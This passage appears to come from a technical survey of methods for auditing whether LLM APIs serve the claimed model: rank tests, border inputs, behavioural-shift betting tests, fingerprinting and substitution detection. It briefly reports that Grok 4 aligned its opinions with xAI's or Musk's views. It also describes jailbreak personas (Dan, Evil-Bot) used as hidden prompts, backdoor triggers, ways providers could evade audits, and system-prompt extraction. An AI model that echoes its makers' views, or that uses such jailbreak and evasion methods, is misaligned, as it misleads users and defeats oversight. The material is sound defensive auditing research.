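Logprob tracking's ROC AUC of 0.915 in TinyChange is not comparable with the power AUCs for RUT. The ROC AUC is the probability that the statistic is larger when the original is compared with an altered version than when it is compared with itself. It is calculated for the case where the altered version answers every request, while the power AUC averages over all substitution rates.

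Suppose a test's scores follow bell curves of equal width and it detects some change with a ROC AUC of 0.915. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its power is about 62% if the altered model answers every request. Its power AUC is about 0.28, lower than RUT's 0.392 on the 4-bit Gemma. The two scores also come from experiments on different changes, so they don't show that RUT is more sensitive.

### Detecting small changes from text alone

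Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, B3IT, that needs only text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the most likely first token.

At a low temperature, a tie makes the output extremely sensitive to small changes. If two tokens have logits that differ by $\delta$, the probability of the leading one is

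$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta/T}}$$

If two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose fine-tuning then raises one token's logit by 0.1. Its probability rises to only 52.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.01. At the lower temperature, an auditor who used to see two different answers now sees only one. If the same token had already been ahead by 1, the auditor would see the same answer before and after fine-tuning and could not detect the change.

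Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test goes to zero if a single token is most likely, and to infinity for almost any change to the weights if two or more tokens tie for most likely. In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but limited numerical precision can create them, and hardware noise can change which token comes out ahead in a near-tie.

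To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers vary. Leaving aside models that had to reason before answering, the researchers found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints, trying up to 2,000 prompts on each. They recommend monitoring five border inputs, collecting 50 responses to each as a reference and three to each in every later check.

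In the simplest version of the method, the auditor reports a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets. With three responses per prompt, this would cause frequent false alarms. When two tokens are equally likely, all three responses are identical a quarter of the time, so an unchanged endpoint would fail on at least one of five prompts in 76% of checks. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how far the answer frequencies had moved on each prompt and averaged this over the five prompts. An unchanged endpoint gives three identical answers on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

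B3IT achieved a ROC AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the Hamming test reached 0.61, even after the researchers adapted it to temperature zero, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of full fine-tuning. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier table because this experiment covered nine models and included smaller changes. The costs aren't directly comparable either, because B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour, while logprob tracking would cost about $1.40 a year with ten requests an hour.

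B3IT compares an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Comparing them with a local copy's outputs would be difficult because ties depend partly on hardware and software. If a prompt was a border input on one provider's endpoint, the odds that it was also one on another provider's endpoint for the same model were only 2.4 times as high as for other prompts.

### A changed model is not necessarily a harmful one

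One training step on an ordinary conversation at a learning rate of one millionth is unlikely to make a difference users would notice. A test that detects this step will also detect many other harmless changes. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that logprob tracking can't distinguish a model update from an infrastructure change, and suggest using it as a cheap alarm that prompts closer investigation.

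RUT has the same limitation. It correctly flagged both the copies trained on Alpaca and those trained on BeaverTails, because neither had the output distribution of the original. But the auditor can't determine which of the two datasets the provider used from the rejected null hypothesis or from the size of the difference. A harmless change in formatting can alter nearly every response, while a model that has stopped refusing one kind of dangerous request may be almost unchanged on everyday prompts.

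Knowing the training data isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning made a model more harmful. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, ahead of one that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less.

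### Testing for a change in behavior

To test whether a model has become more harmful, Richter and colleagues send each prompt to the original model and the current one, then use a separate program to score how harmful each response is, from 0 to 1. For toxicity, they used Google's Perspective API and prompts from a dataset designed to provoke toxic text. The test compares the distributions of these scores, so it can't detect differences between responses that don't affect the scores.

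It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

$$S_t = \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores of the original and current models. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the original. The tolerance, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the auditor will accept. If the true change is within the tolerance, the stake doesn't grow on average. The auditor reports a change when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 5%.

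If the stake grows by 5% per prompt with the tolerance at zero, it passes 20 after 62 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.076, the same evidence would shrink the stake by almost 3% per prompt, and the auditor would report nothing.

The 5% limit holds however often the auditor checks the stake, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, repeating it after every batch of responses increases the chance of a false alarm.

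The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training and saved ten versions during the process. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared the original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

To choose a tolerance, they measured how much toxicity scores shifted when they changed only the original model's sampling settings. With this tolerance of 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts, the test detected all five versions trained on unrelated tasks in every trial. At higher tolerances, it stopped flagging the versions whose toxicity had changed less.

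The test also detects improvements. When the researchers scored translation quality, it usually took no more than 100 prompts to flag a replacement model that translated much better than the original. An auditor therefore has to check whether the scores rose or fell. The method also needs a program that can score the behavior being tested, and Richter and colleagues note that there is not yet a settled way to score deception and some other complex behaviors.

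### Changes that appear only on rare prompts

Someone can fine-tune a model to behave normally unless a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary prompts are a poor way to find such a backdoor. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, an audit with 100 prompts has a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a secret string of characters, no realistic number of ordinary prompts is enough.

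Including the trigger once may not help either. In a RUT audit, it would produce one unusual rank out of 100, which barely affects the statistic. Testing for harmful behavior has the same problem, because the auditor can score a harmful response only if it appears. Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for such isolated changes.

An auditor might still detect the side effects of planting a backdoor. The training alters weights that the model uses for ordinary prompts, so logprob tracking or B3IT could flag the change even if the auditor never sends the trigger. Neither method has been shown to detect backdoors, since TinyChange doesn't include them. An attacker could also try to hide the side effects by training the model to keep its ordinary answers as close as possible to the original's.

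A dishonest provider can avoid these side effects by leaving the claimed model untouched and sending only prompts that contain the trigger to a second model. No test can detect this unless one of its prompts contains the trigger.

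## Detecting hidden jailbreak prompts and other system prompts

A provider can change how a model behaves without retraining it, by putting a hidden system prompt in front of the user's message. If the added text is $h$, the endpoint answers prompt $x$ according to

$$E_s(y \mid x) = R_s(y \mid h, x)$$

The right side is the reference model with unchanged weights but extra text in its input. The auditor compares the endpoint with $R_s(y \mid x)$, so a test can detect $h$ only through its effect on the replies. Proof that the provider runs the claimed weights would not rule out this kind of change.

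### How altered prompts reached Grok's users

Incidents at xAI in 2025 show that instructions can get into a system prompt without the company deciding to put them there. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, the bot brought up attacks on white farmers in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, the bot answered and then discussed the attacks.

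xAI said that the change had bypassed its code review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes, and after the May incident it published Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

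In July, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an upstream code update that had restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

Users noticed these changes by reading the replies, without needing a statistical test. A scheduled audit could easily have missed them. If run at random times, a monthly audit would have had about a 2% chance of falling within the 16 hours in July, and a daily audit a 67% chance. The auditor would also have had to test the bot on X, because xAI's API might not use the same system prompt.

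### RUT against three jailbreak personas

Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with a hidden jailbreak as the system prompt. They adapted three prompts from a collection of jailbreaks already in use, which Shen and colleagues published in 2024. Each prompt gives the model a character to play: Dan ("Do Anything Now"), who has no restrictions; Anti-Dan, a counterpart to Dan; and Evil-Bot, a malicious assistant. The table shows the power AUC of each test with 100 API responses per audit, as in the quantization experiment.

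| Model | Persona | RUT | Hamming MMD | KS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Dan | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.873 |
| Mistral | Anti-Dan | 0.893 | 0.781 | 0.872 |
| Mistral | Evil-Bot | 0.892 | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| Gemma | Dan | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| Gemma | Anti-Dan | 0.858 | 0.816 | 0.854 |
| Gemma | Evil-Bot | 0.893 | 0.753 | 0.871 |

RUT's power AUC scores are close to the highest it can reach with 100 prompts. By a large-sample approximation, if every jailbroken response ranked above all 100 reference responses, RUT would have a power AUC of only about 0.90 and about 80% power against a provider who used the jailbreak on 14% of requests. At lower rates, too few of the 100 ranks would be extreme to reject the null hypothesis. Five of the six RUT scores lie between 0.888 and 0.895, which suggests that nearly every jailbroken response fell at or beyond the edge of the reference range.

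The KS baseline, which had a power AUC of only 0.017 on the 4-bit copy of Gemma, almost catches up here. With 100 API scores and 10,000 reference scores, it rejects when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.137. If jailbroken responses always score higher than genuine ones, 14 of them among the 100 produce a gap of at least 0.14, and the test flags the endpoint. A test that flags every endpoint with at least 14% jailbroken responses and none below that rate has a power AUC of about 0.86, which is roughly what the baseline achieved. Its overly strict threshold greatly reduces its power when the two models' scores overlap substantially, but has little effect when they barely overlap.

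Anti-Dan on Gemma gave RUT its lowest score and the Hamming test its highest. This could be because the persona begins most replies with the same phrase. The API's responses would then match one another in many positions, which would raise the average similarity within the API set and therefore the estimated MMD. The reference model may also use the phrase sometimes, which would make it less unusual under RUT's scoring.

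### Why a persona is easier to detect than a 4-bit copy

A hidden prompt can be easier to detect than 4-bit quantization, even though the prompt changes none of the model's weights and quantization changes nearly all of them. By the bell-curve approximation, an auditor would need about 30 times as many test prompts to detect the 4-bit Gemma as reliably as Gemma with the Dan prompt.

The reason is that RUT measures changes in the text, and only in its first 30 tokens. In the measurements by Karvonen and colleagues, 4-bit rounding changed two or three tokens in a response of that length. If each replacement is the reference model's second choice instead of its first, the log-rank rises by between 0.05 and 0.07. A persona changes how the model opens a reply, since the model may greet the user in character or announce that it is ignoring its rules. If the first six tokens of such an opening each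 rank around 100th, they raise the log-rank by

$$\frac{6 \times \ln 100}{30} \approx 0.92$$

This is more than ten times the effect of the rounding.

The opening also provides more evidence than the rest of the response. RUT scores each token given the text before it, so once that text includes a few words in character, the reference model starts to predict more of them. In a 300-token response, the same six tokens would add only 0.09 to the average. Cutting responses off at 30 tokens therefore probably makes personas easier to detect, as well as saving money.

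The auditor doesn't have to ask for anything dangerous, because the persona also shows up in answers to harmless questions. The experiment's prompts came from ordinary conversations, so it measured how visible the persona was, not how much harm it did. A jailbreak that told the model to comply with dangerous requests and otherwise answer as usual could be just as harmful and much harder to detect.

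### Ordinary system prompts

Some evidence suggests that tests can detect less dramatic prompts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added various system messages to small open models without changing the weights, then ran RUT and the Hamming MMD test once on each model. The first three rows of the table cover five models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the last two rows cover six models with up to 8 billion.

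| Added system message | Flagged by RUT | Flagged by Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|
| A single space | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Customer-service role, about 50 tokens | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| General safety policy | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent that uses tools | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

RUT's single flag in the first row may be a false alarm, since a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags at least one of five honest endpoints 23% of the time. Five flags out of five are very unlikely to be chance. The Hamming test used 1,250 API responses per model and RUT used 100, which may be why the Hamming test reacted to a single space.

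Wang and colleagues count all of these flags as mistakes, because the weights are the claimed ones and honest providers often add such text. An auditor looking for hidden instructions would count them as successful detections. The customer-service result is the most informative because RUT's questions came from general conversations. A role that has little to do with a question can evidently change the answer, at least in very small models. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant instructions, which would make the same prompt harder to detect.

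### Instructions that apply to only some topics

The personas, roles and policies in these experiments apply to every conversation. But someone could slant a model's answers about one company or election by adding a sentence or two about it to the system prompt. No published experiment has shown that RUT can detect such an instruction with ordinary prompts.

If the instruction affects only a share $t$ of the auditor's prompts, the ranks follow the same formula as under partial substitution, with $t$ in place of $q$. Even if every affected response ranks above all its reference responses, the auditor needs about 100 prompts for 80% power when $t$ is 14%, about 800 when it is 5%, and about 20,000 when it is 1%. With 100 reference responses per prompt, the 20,000-prompt audit would take two million local generations. An auditor who guesses the instruction's topic can ask only about that topic,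 which raises $t$ to nearly 100%, so a small audit may be enough.

The May incident shows that an instruction about one topic can affect answers about others. The change to Grok's prompt concerned one political subject, but it also affected an answer about baseball. A better-written instruction would probably have been harder to notice. Later in July, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, had been searching for the views of xAI or Musk and aligning its answers with them. The company edited the prompt to prevent this. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, singled out a new line telling Grok to base its responses on its own analysis. That line could change many answers to questions of opinion but have little effect on a request for a recipe.

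Even an irrelevant instruction in the system prompt can shift the logits slightly, because the model processes the whole prompt on every request. Logprob tracking might detect this shift using only the user prompt "x". Chauvin and colleagues list system-prompt changes among those the method should detect, but they tested it only on fine-tuning, pruning and random noise. Over several months of monitoring 14 xAI endpoints, they found one change, on Grok 4, and the method can't show whether a new prompt caused it.

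### Slight changes to every reply

A hidden instruction can also be hard to notice because it changes each reply only slightly. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 short book reviews with its normal system prompt and 3,000 with each of two altered versions. One version had an extra line calling the model the darkest and saddest ever, and the other had a line calling it the brightest and happiest. Both lines began by telling the model to ignore what followed.

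The researchers couldn't readily see the difference by reading the reviews. They then scored each review's sentiment from −1 to 1 with a word-list program and compared the scores with a KS test. The average score fell from 0.584 to 0.420 with the "sad" line and to 0.480 with the "happy" line, so an auditor can't assume that a hidden instruction shifts sentiment in the direction it names. The test separated both altered versions from the original, with p-values below $10^{-24}$.

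An audit could use far fewer reviews than this. If it compared average sentiment, it would need about 200 reviews from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the "sad" line, and about 1,500 to tell the two altered versions apart.

These figures are for an auditor who already knows what to measure. The hidden lines were about mood, and the researchers measured mood in responses that were all reviews, where mood matters. An auditor who doesn't know what the instruction says can test a dozen features at once, but each then needs a p-value below about 0.004, instead of 0.05, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

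Style also matters when the owner of a system prompt wants to know whether someone has copied it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 responses from four model families and found that the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in the outputs. Their method recognised copied prompts on the same model with an AUC of 0.876. But on MNLI, a benchmark with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to chance. A formal tone helps a copier, whose outputs only have to differ from the original's, but it could expose a provider hiding a prompt from RUT, whose outputs have to match the reference model's. Such a provider would do better to tell the model to keep its usual style, though nobody appears to have tested this against RUT.

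### Checking whether a hidden prompt is the cause

A flag from RUT or the Hamming test doesn't show whether the provider changed the prompt or the weights. Input token counts, which APIs usually report for billing, can help. Wang and colleagues sent short messages to 75 endpoints for open models on OpenRouter and compared the reported counts with their own, calculated from each model's official template. A constant excess suggests that the provider has added text.

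The reported token counts differed from those expected under the official template on 44% of the endpoints, but only nine endpoints showed a constant excess. The excess was 25 tokens on one endpoint for Llama-3.2-3B and a single token on five others, which is too short to be much of an instruction. A jailbreak prompt of several hundred words would be easy to see in the count unless the provider subtracted its tokens.

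An auditor can also test which tools a model chooses, since prompts affect this less than they affect wording. *AgentProv* offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as four functions for creating a calendar event, and records which one it picks over 1,000 requests. This test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but flagged only one of the 15 combinations of model and added message in the first three rows of the table. If the text fails an audit but the tool choices pass, a hidden prompt is a more likely explanation than a different model. Quantization could also explain this result, because the tool test missed a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

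The most direct approach is to get the model to reveal its system prompt. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% on commercial models. The model may output an invented or inaccurate prompt, but if the weights are open, the auditor can check it by giving the extracted prompt to the reference model and repeating the audit with new questions. If the ranks are now close to uniform, that prompt, or one with much the same effect, explains the difference.

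## Detecting replacement by a different model

Replacing the claimed model with a different one usually changes the text far more than quantizing it does. Developers use different training data and train their models to write differently, for example in how an answer opens. These differences show up in most responses, so a small audit is often enough to detect the replacement. Models that share much of their training, including the small and large versions of the same model, are harder to tell apart.

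### Why a smaller sibling is harder to catch

Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on five models: Llama-3.2 with 3 and 11 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion, and Mistral-7B. They used each model both as the claimed model and as the substitute for each of the others. They report that RUT had the highest power AUC across the pairs, ahead of the Hamming MMD test and the KS baseline.

Gao and colleagues ran the Hamming test on 13 models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI. They collected 250 responses from each model across 25 Wikipedia prompts and compared them character by character. The test detected the swap in every trial, except when one Llama model replaced another. It distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B in 75% of trials, and Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B in 76%.

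The two Llama results are almost the same, although the models in the first pair differ nearly ninefold in size and those in the second pair are the same size. When the researchers estimated the distances between all 13 models, models from the same family generally clustered together, while models of similar size did not. They conclude that factors such as training data matter more than scale. However, models that share a brand name aren't always similar: GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were far apart, which may mean that OpenAI trained them differently.

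This is a problem for customers because a smaller model from the same family is a tempting substitute. Such a swap is still easier to detect than quantization, since the same character-by-character test detected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B only 38% of the time. But the test's power of 75% drops sharply if the provider substitutes on only some requests. If it substitutes on half of them, the expected distance falls to a quarter of its value under full substitution, and the power falls to about 14% under a normal approximation.

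Character comparisons lose power partly because words differ in length. If one response has "the cat sat" and another "the kitten sat", a token comparison still matches "sat", but a character comparison doesn't, because "kitten" is longer and shifts "sat" to a later position. An auditor could run both sets of text through the claimed model's tokenizer before comparing them, which may recover some of the lost power.

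A large distance doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Gao and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.03 between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the reference weights, about the same as between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's responses were less varied than the reference model's, which a change in decoding settings alone could cause.

### Asking which model it is

RUT and the Hamming test check whether an endpoint runs the claimed model. An auditor who also wants to know which model it actually runs needs a library of candidates to compare it with. Identification requires only samples of each candidate's text, so it also works for closed models.

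One approach is to train a text classifier on labelled responses from each candidate model. According to Cai and colleagues, Sun and colleagues achieved about 98% accuracy in distinguishing different models and about 80% in distinguishing larger from smaller models in the same series. The earlier experiments showed that such classifiers do no better than guessing on quantized copies.

If the classifier is right about 80% of single responses and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 responses is right almost 99% of the time. If a provider sends a fifth of requests to the smaller sibling, the share of responses that the classifier labels as the sibling's rises from 20% to 32%. An auditor needs about 80 responses for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. But the auditor has to suspect that sibling beforehand and collect enough text from both models to train the classifier.

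Asking a model its name is a simple but unreliable way to detect replacement. Cai and colleagues asked several models and their FP8 copies 500 times each. The answers gave at most the family and the developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, so this method can't expose a small model sold as a larger one from the same family. A provider can also supply a false answer in the system prompt. When the researchers told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, from Meta, correct identifications fell sharply, although some responses contradicted the instruction.

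An endpoint that serves the advertised model can also fail this check. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong name or developer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, openchat_3.5 answered ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. This usually happens because developers train models on text written by other models, often OpenAI's.

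### Eight questions for 42 models

A wrong answer can still help to identify a model if the model gives it consistently. When asked which model it is, Phi-3-mini answers GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers Phi, so the question separates two models from the same family. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap on this idea. Its name refers to Nmap, a tool that security testers use to find out what software a remote computer runs. LLMmap was similarly intended, originally, to identify the model an application uses before testing the application for weaknesses.

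LLMmap looks for questions with two properties. Different models should answer them differently, and the same model should answer them in much the same way whatever its system prompt or sampling settings. If $d$ measures how much two answers differ, a good question $x$ makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d\big(M_v(x),\,M_{v'}(x)\big)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d\big(s(M_v(x)),\,s'(M_v(x))\big)\big]$$

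Here $M_v$ is version $v$ of a model, and $s$ and $s'$ are two ways of configuring it. Requests that a model will refuse work well as test prompts because developers give their models distinctive refusals, and a system prompt rarely changes them. Questions about ethics or the model's own training also help, as do questions that mix languages.

The researchers started with about 50 questions and used a search procedure to choose eight that work well together. A small neural network uses the eight answers to classify the model as one of 42 versions. It was right more than 95% of the time, even though the researchers varied the temperature, the system prompt and the surrounding application. It could also distinguish two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in how much text they can process at once.

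This classifier always picks one of its 42 models, so it is wrong whenever the provider runs a model outside the list. A second version of LLMmap turns the eight answers into a list of numbers, called a signature, and looks for the nearest signature in a database. The auditor can add new models to the database without retraining the network, and a signature far from all the others may indicate an unknown model. A closed model's signature goes out of date when the developer updates the model under the same name.

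### Fingerprints from one-word answers

LLMmap relies on a few revealing questions, whereas Bruckner used trivial one-word questions and measured how often each answer appeared. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts. The most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o mainly answered 42, 37 or 57.

A full fingerprint covers ten such tasks, including a letter, a color, an animal, a city and a coin flip, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That gives 40 combinations, which Bruckner calls cells. He compares two models' answers in a cell with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

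$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)}+\frac12\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)},\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

Here $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ from each model. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. If one model always outputs 42 and another outputs 42 and 37 equally often, the result is 0.31. The distance between two fingerprints is the average of this result over the cells.

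To verify a claim, the auditor accepts the endpoint if its distance from the reference fingerprint is below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold means accepting fewer impostors but rejecting more genuine models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. Bruckner estimated this rate for 165 models, using half of each model's answers as the reference and the other half as the sample to check.

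| Cells | Requests, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The method is cheap. Collecting all 326,047 responses cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model, and an audit with 16 cells costs a few cents at most. But even with all 40 cells, the error rate is 7.3%, so on average about 12 of the other 164 models would pass as the claimed one.

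The error rate is also likely to be higher in a real audit, where the reference usually comes from a different provider. In Bruckner's data, using another provider's deployment as the reference lowered the ROC AUC from 0.971 to 0.880. That corresponds to an equal error rate of about 20% under a bell-curve approximation. Some of the apparent errors may be correct detections, since one of the two providers could have been serving an altered copy.

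Models from the same family also tend to have similar fingerprints. When Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor, he was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. One of the closest matches was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight version of Qwen3. The distance between their fingerprints was 0.141, almost exactly the median for two halves of a single model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about intent, and the fingerprints can't show how the resemblance arose.

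The study excludes models that must reason before they answer, because their one-word answers come from a different process. It also excludes some flagship chat endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word, which suggested hidden reasoning. An auditor can't assume that the published error rates apply to these models.

### Setting the number of requests in advance

Most of these methods use a fixed number of requests, although some pairs of models are much harder to tell apart than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a method that estimates the required number of requests before the auditor sends any to the suspect endpoint.

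IRIS uses the requests for random strings described earlier. It converts each string into 179 numbers, such as how often each symbol appears and how long runs of repeated symbols are. A classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that each model in the library produced the string. The string's score is the negative logarithm of the probability for the claimed model, so a high score means the claimed model is an unlikely source. The auditor averages the scores over all responses.

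Next comes a small pilot with known models, using averages of up to four responses. If $A(m)$ is the ROC AUC with $m$ responses, the error $1 - A(m)$ shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each extra response, so the auditor can fit a straight line to its logarithm:

$$\log\big(1-A(m)\big)\approx a-I\,m \qquad\text{and so}\qquad m=\frac{a-\log\delta}{I}$$

Here $a$ and $I$ are the intercept and slope from the pilot, and $\delta$ is the error the auditor will accept. If the error is 0.20 with one response, 0.10 with two and 0.05 with three, it halves with each added response, and six responses bring it below 0.01. If it starts at 0.40 and falls by 10% with each added response, the auditor needs almost 40. IRIS uses cautious estimates of $a$ and $I$ because estimates from a short pilot tend to be slightly optimistic.

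Planning audits this way makes better use of the same budget. In a test with six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the planned audits reached their target accuracy for 87% of pairs, using about nine requests on average. Giving every pair the same number of requests reached the target for 73%.

A well-chosen prompt evidently makes siblings much easier to tell apart. In the Qwen3 experiment, the Hamming test separated the six siblings with an average ROC AUC of 0.993, using eight strings of 16 coin flips from each source. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the same test missed a quarter of the swaps between two sizes of Llama after 250 Wikipedia responses. The comparison is only rough because the models differ. Coin-flip requests are also conspicuous, like other repeated prompts.

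RUT scored only 0.726 on the same strings. Log-rank is poorly suited to coin flips because it depends mainly on how often the model picked the less likely side, so many different strings get similar scores. RUT's standard procedure uses a hundred varied prompts, so this result is little evidence of how well it would detect the same swaps in ordinary text.

### Naming a substitute that answers only some requests

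If the provider substitutes another model on only some requests, the average score changes less, so IRIS instead counts the tells described earlier. Across 17 models on OpenRouter, the median pair of models needed roughly 64 requests to reach a ROC AUC of 0.95 when 5% of requests were substituted, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Under a normal approximation, a ROC AUC of 0.95 means that the test detects a substituting provider about 75% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

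IRIS can also identify the substitute from the same responses. It averages the classifier's probabilities over all of them, then finds the mixture of models in the library that best reproduces that average. If the responses don't resemble those of any model in the library closely enough, IRIS reports the substitute as unknown. Detection depends less on the library than identification does. Leaving the substitute out of the library reduced average detection power at a 30% substitution rate only from 0.85 to 0.78.

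These power figures again exclude the hardest pairs, which include different sizes of Qwen3, pairs of GPT-4 models, and pairs of Google's closed Gemini and open Gemma models. The good results on the six Qwen3 siblings came from averaging several responses that all had the same source, which can reveal a small difference. But detecting occasional substitution with IRIS requires tells, and closely related models produce few of them.

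A flag from IRIS doesn't prove that the provider replaced the model. In a comparison of providers that all offered the same open-weight model, IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute this to quantization and differences in the low-level code that runs on the graphics cards.

### Why a durable fingerprint misses fine-tuning

Developers often want a fingerprint that still identifies their model after someone else has fine-tuned it or put it into a product. Zhu and colleagues point out that an auditor wants the opposite, a test whose result changes if the provider has fine-tuned the model.

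A fingerprint meant to survive fine-tuning requires different questions from an audit meant to detect it. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each of two questions 90% of the time. After fine-tuning, it gives that answer to the first question 50% of the time and to the second 88% of the time. The designer of the fingerprint would keep the second question and discard the first. But an auditor would prefer the first, because it takes only eight responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the fine-tuning, compared with about 1,500 for the second.

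LLMmap similarly favors questions whose answers stay the same when the system prompt changes, so it can correctly identify a model that is running with a hidden jailbreak prompt. An auditor therefore can't use a correct identification to rule out that the provider has added such a prompt.

Fingerprints not designed to be durable may not survive further training. In Bruckner's data, Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, was still closest to three DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Nemotron Super, which derives from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so an auditor relying on the fingerprint alone would have put it in the wrong family.

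A fingerprint match is evidence of a model's origin, but the auditor still needs a test such as RUT to find out whether the provider has altered the model. Dishonest providers can spoof fingerprints, according to work cited in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, so a match is weaker evidence when the provider expects the check.

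## Keeping honest differences in serving from counting as substitution

A test sensitive enough to detect a quantized or fine-tuned copy may also flag a provider who runs exactly the claimed weights. The provider has to choose decoding settings, a prompt format, software and hardware, and each choice can change the text. If the auditor makes different choices for the reference copy, the two output distributions differ, and a good test will detect the difference. The auditor therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable and design the test to allow them.

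### What honest providers change

Besides the temperature, providers often change which tokens the software may draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to $p$. Penalties discourage repetition. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, and a repetition penalty usually divides a positive logit by a fixed factor. The table applies these settings to the three-token toy vocabulary at a temperature of 1, assuming only A has appeared so far.

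| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Presence penalty of 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The repetition penalty moves the probabilities about as far as the rounding errors did in the quantization example, and the presence penalty moves them much further.

Providers also wrap the user's message in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and may add a default system prompt. Gao and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date. The APIs reported prompt lengths that matched the older Llama 3 template instead, so the researchers used that template for their reference copy. Two months later, one provider had switched to the version with the date. An auditor who reused the old reference would then have compared answers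 to two different prompts.

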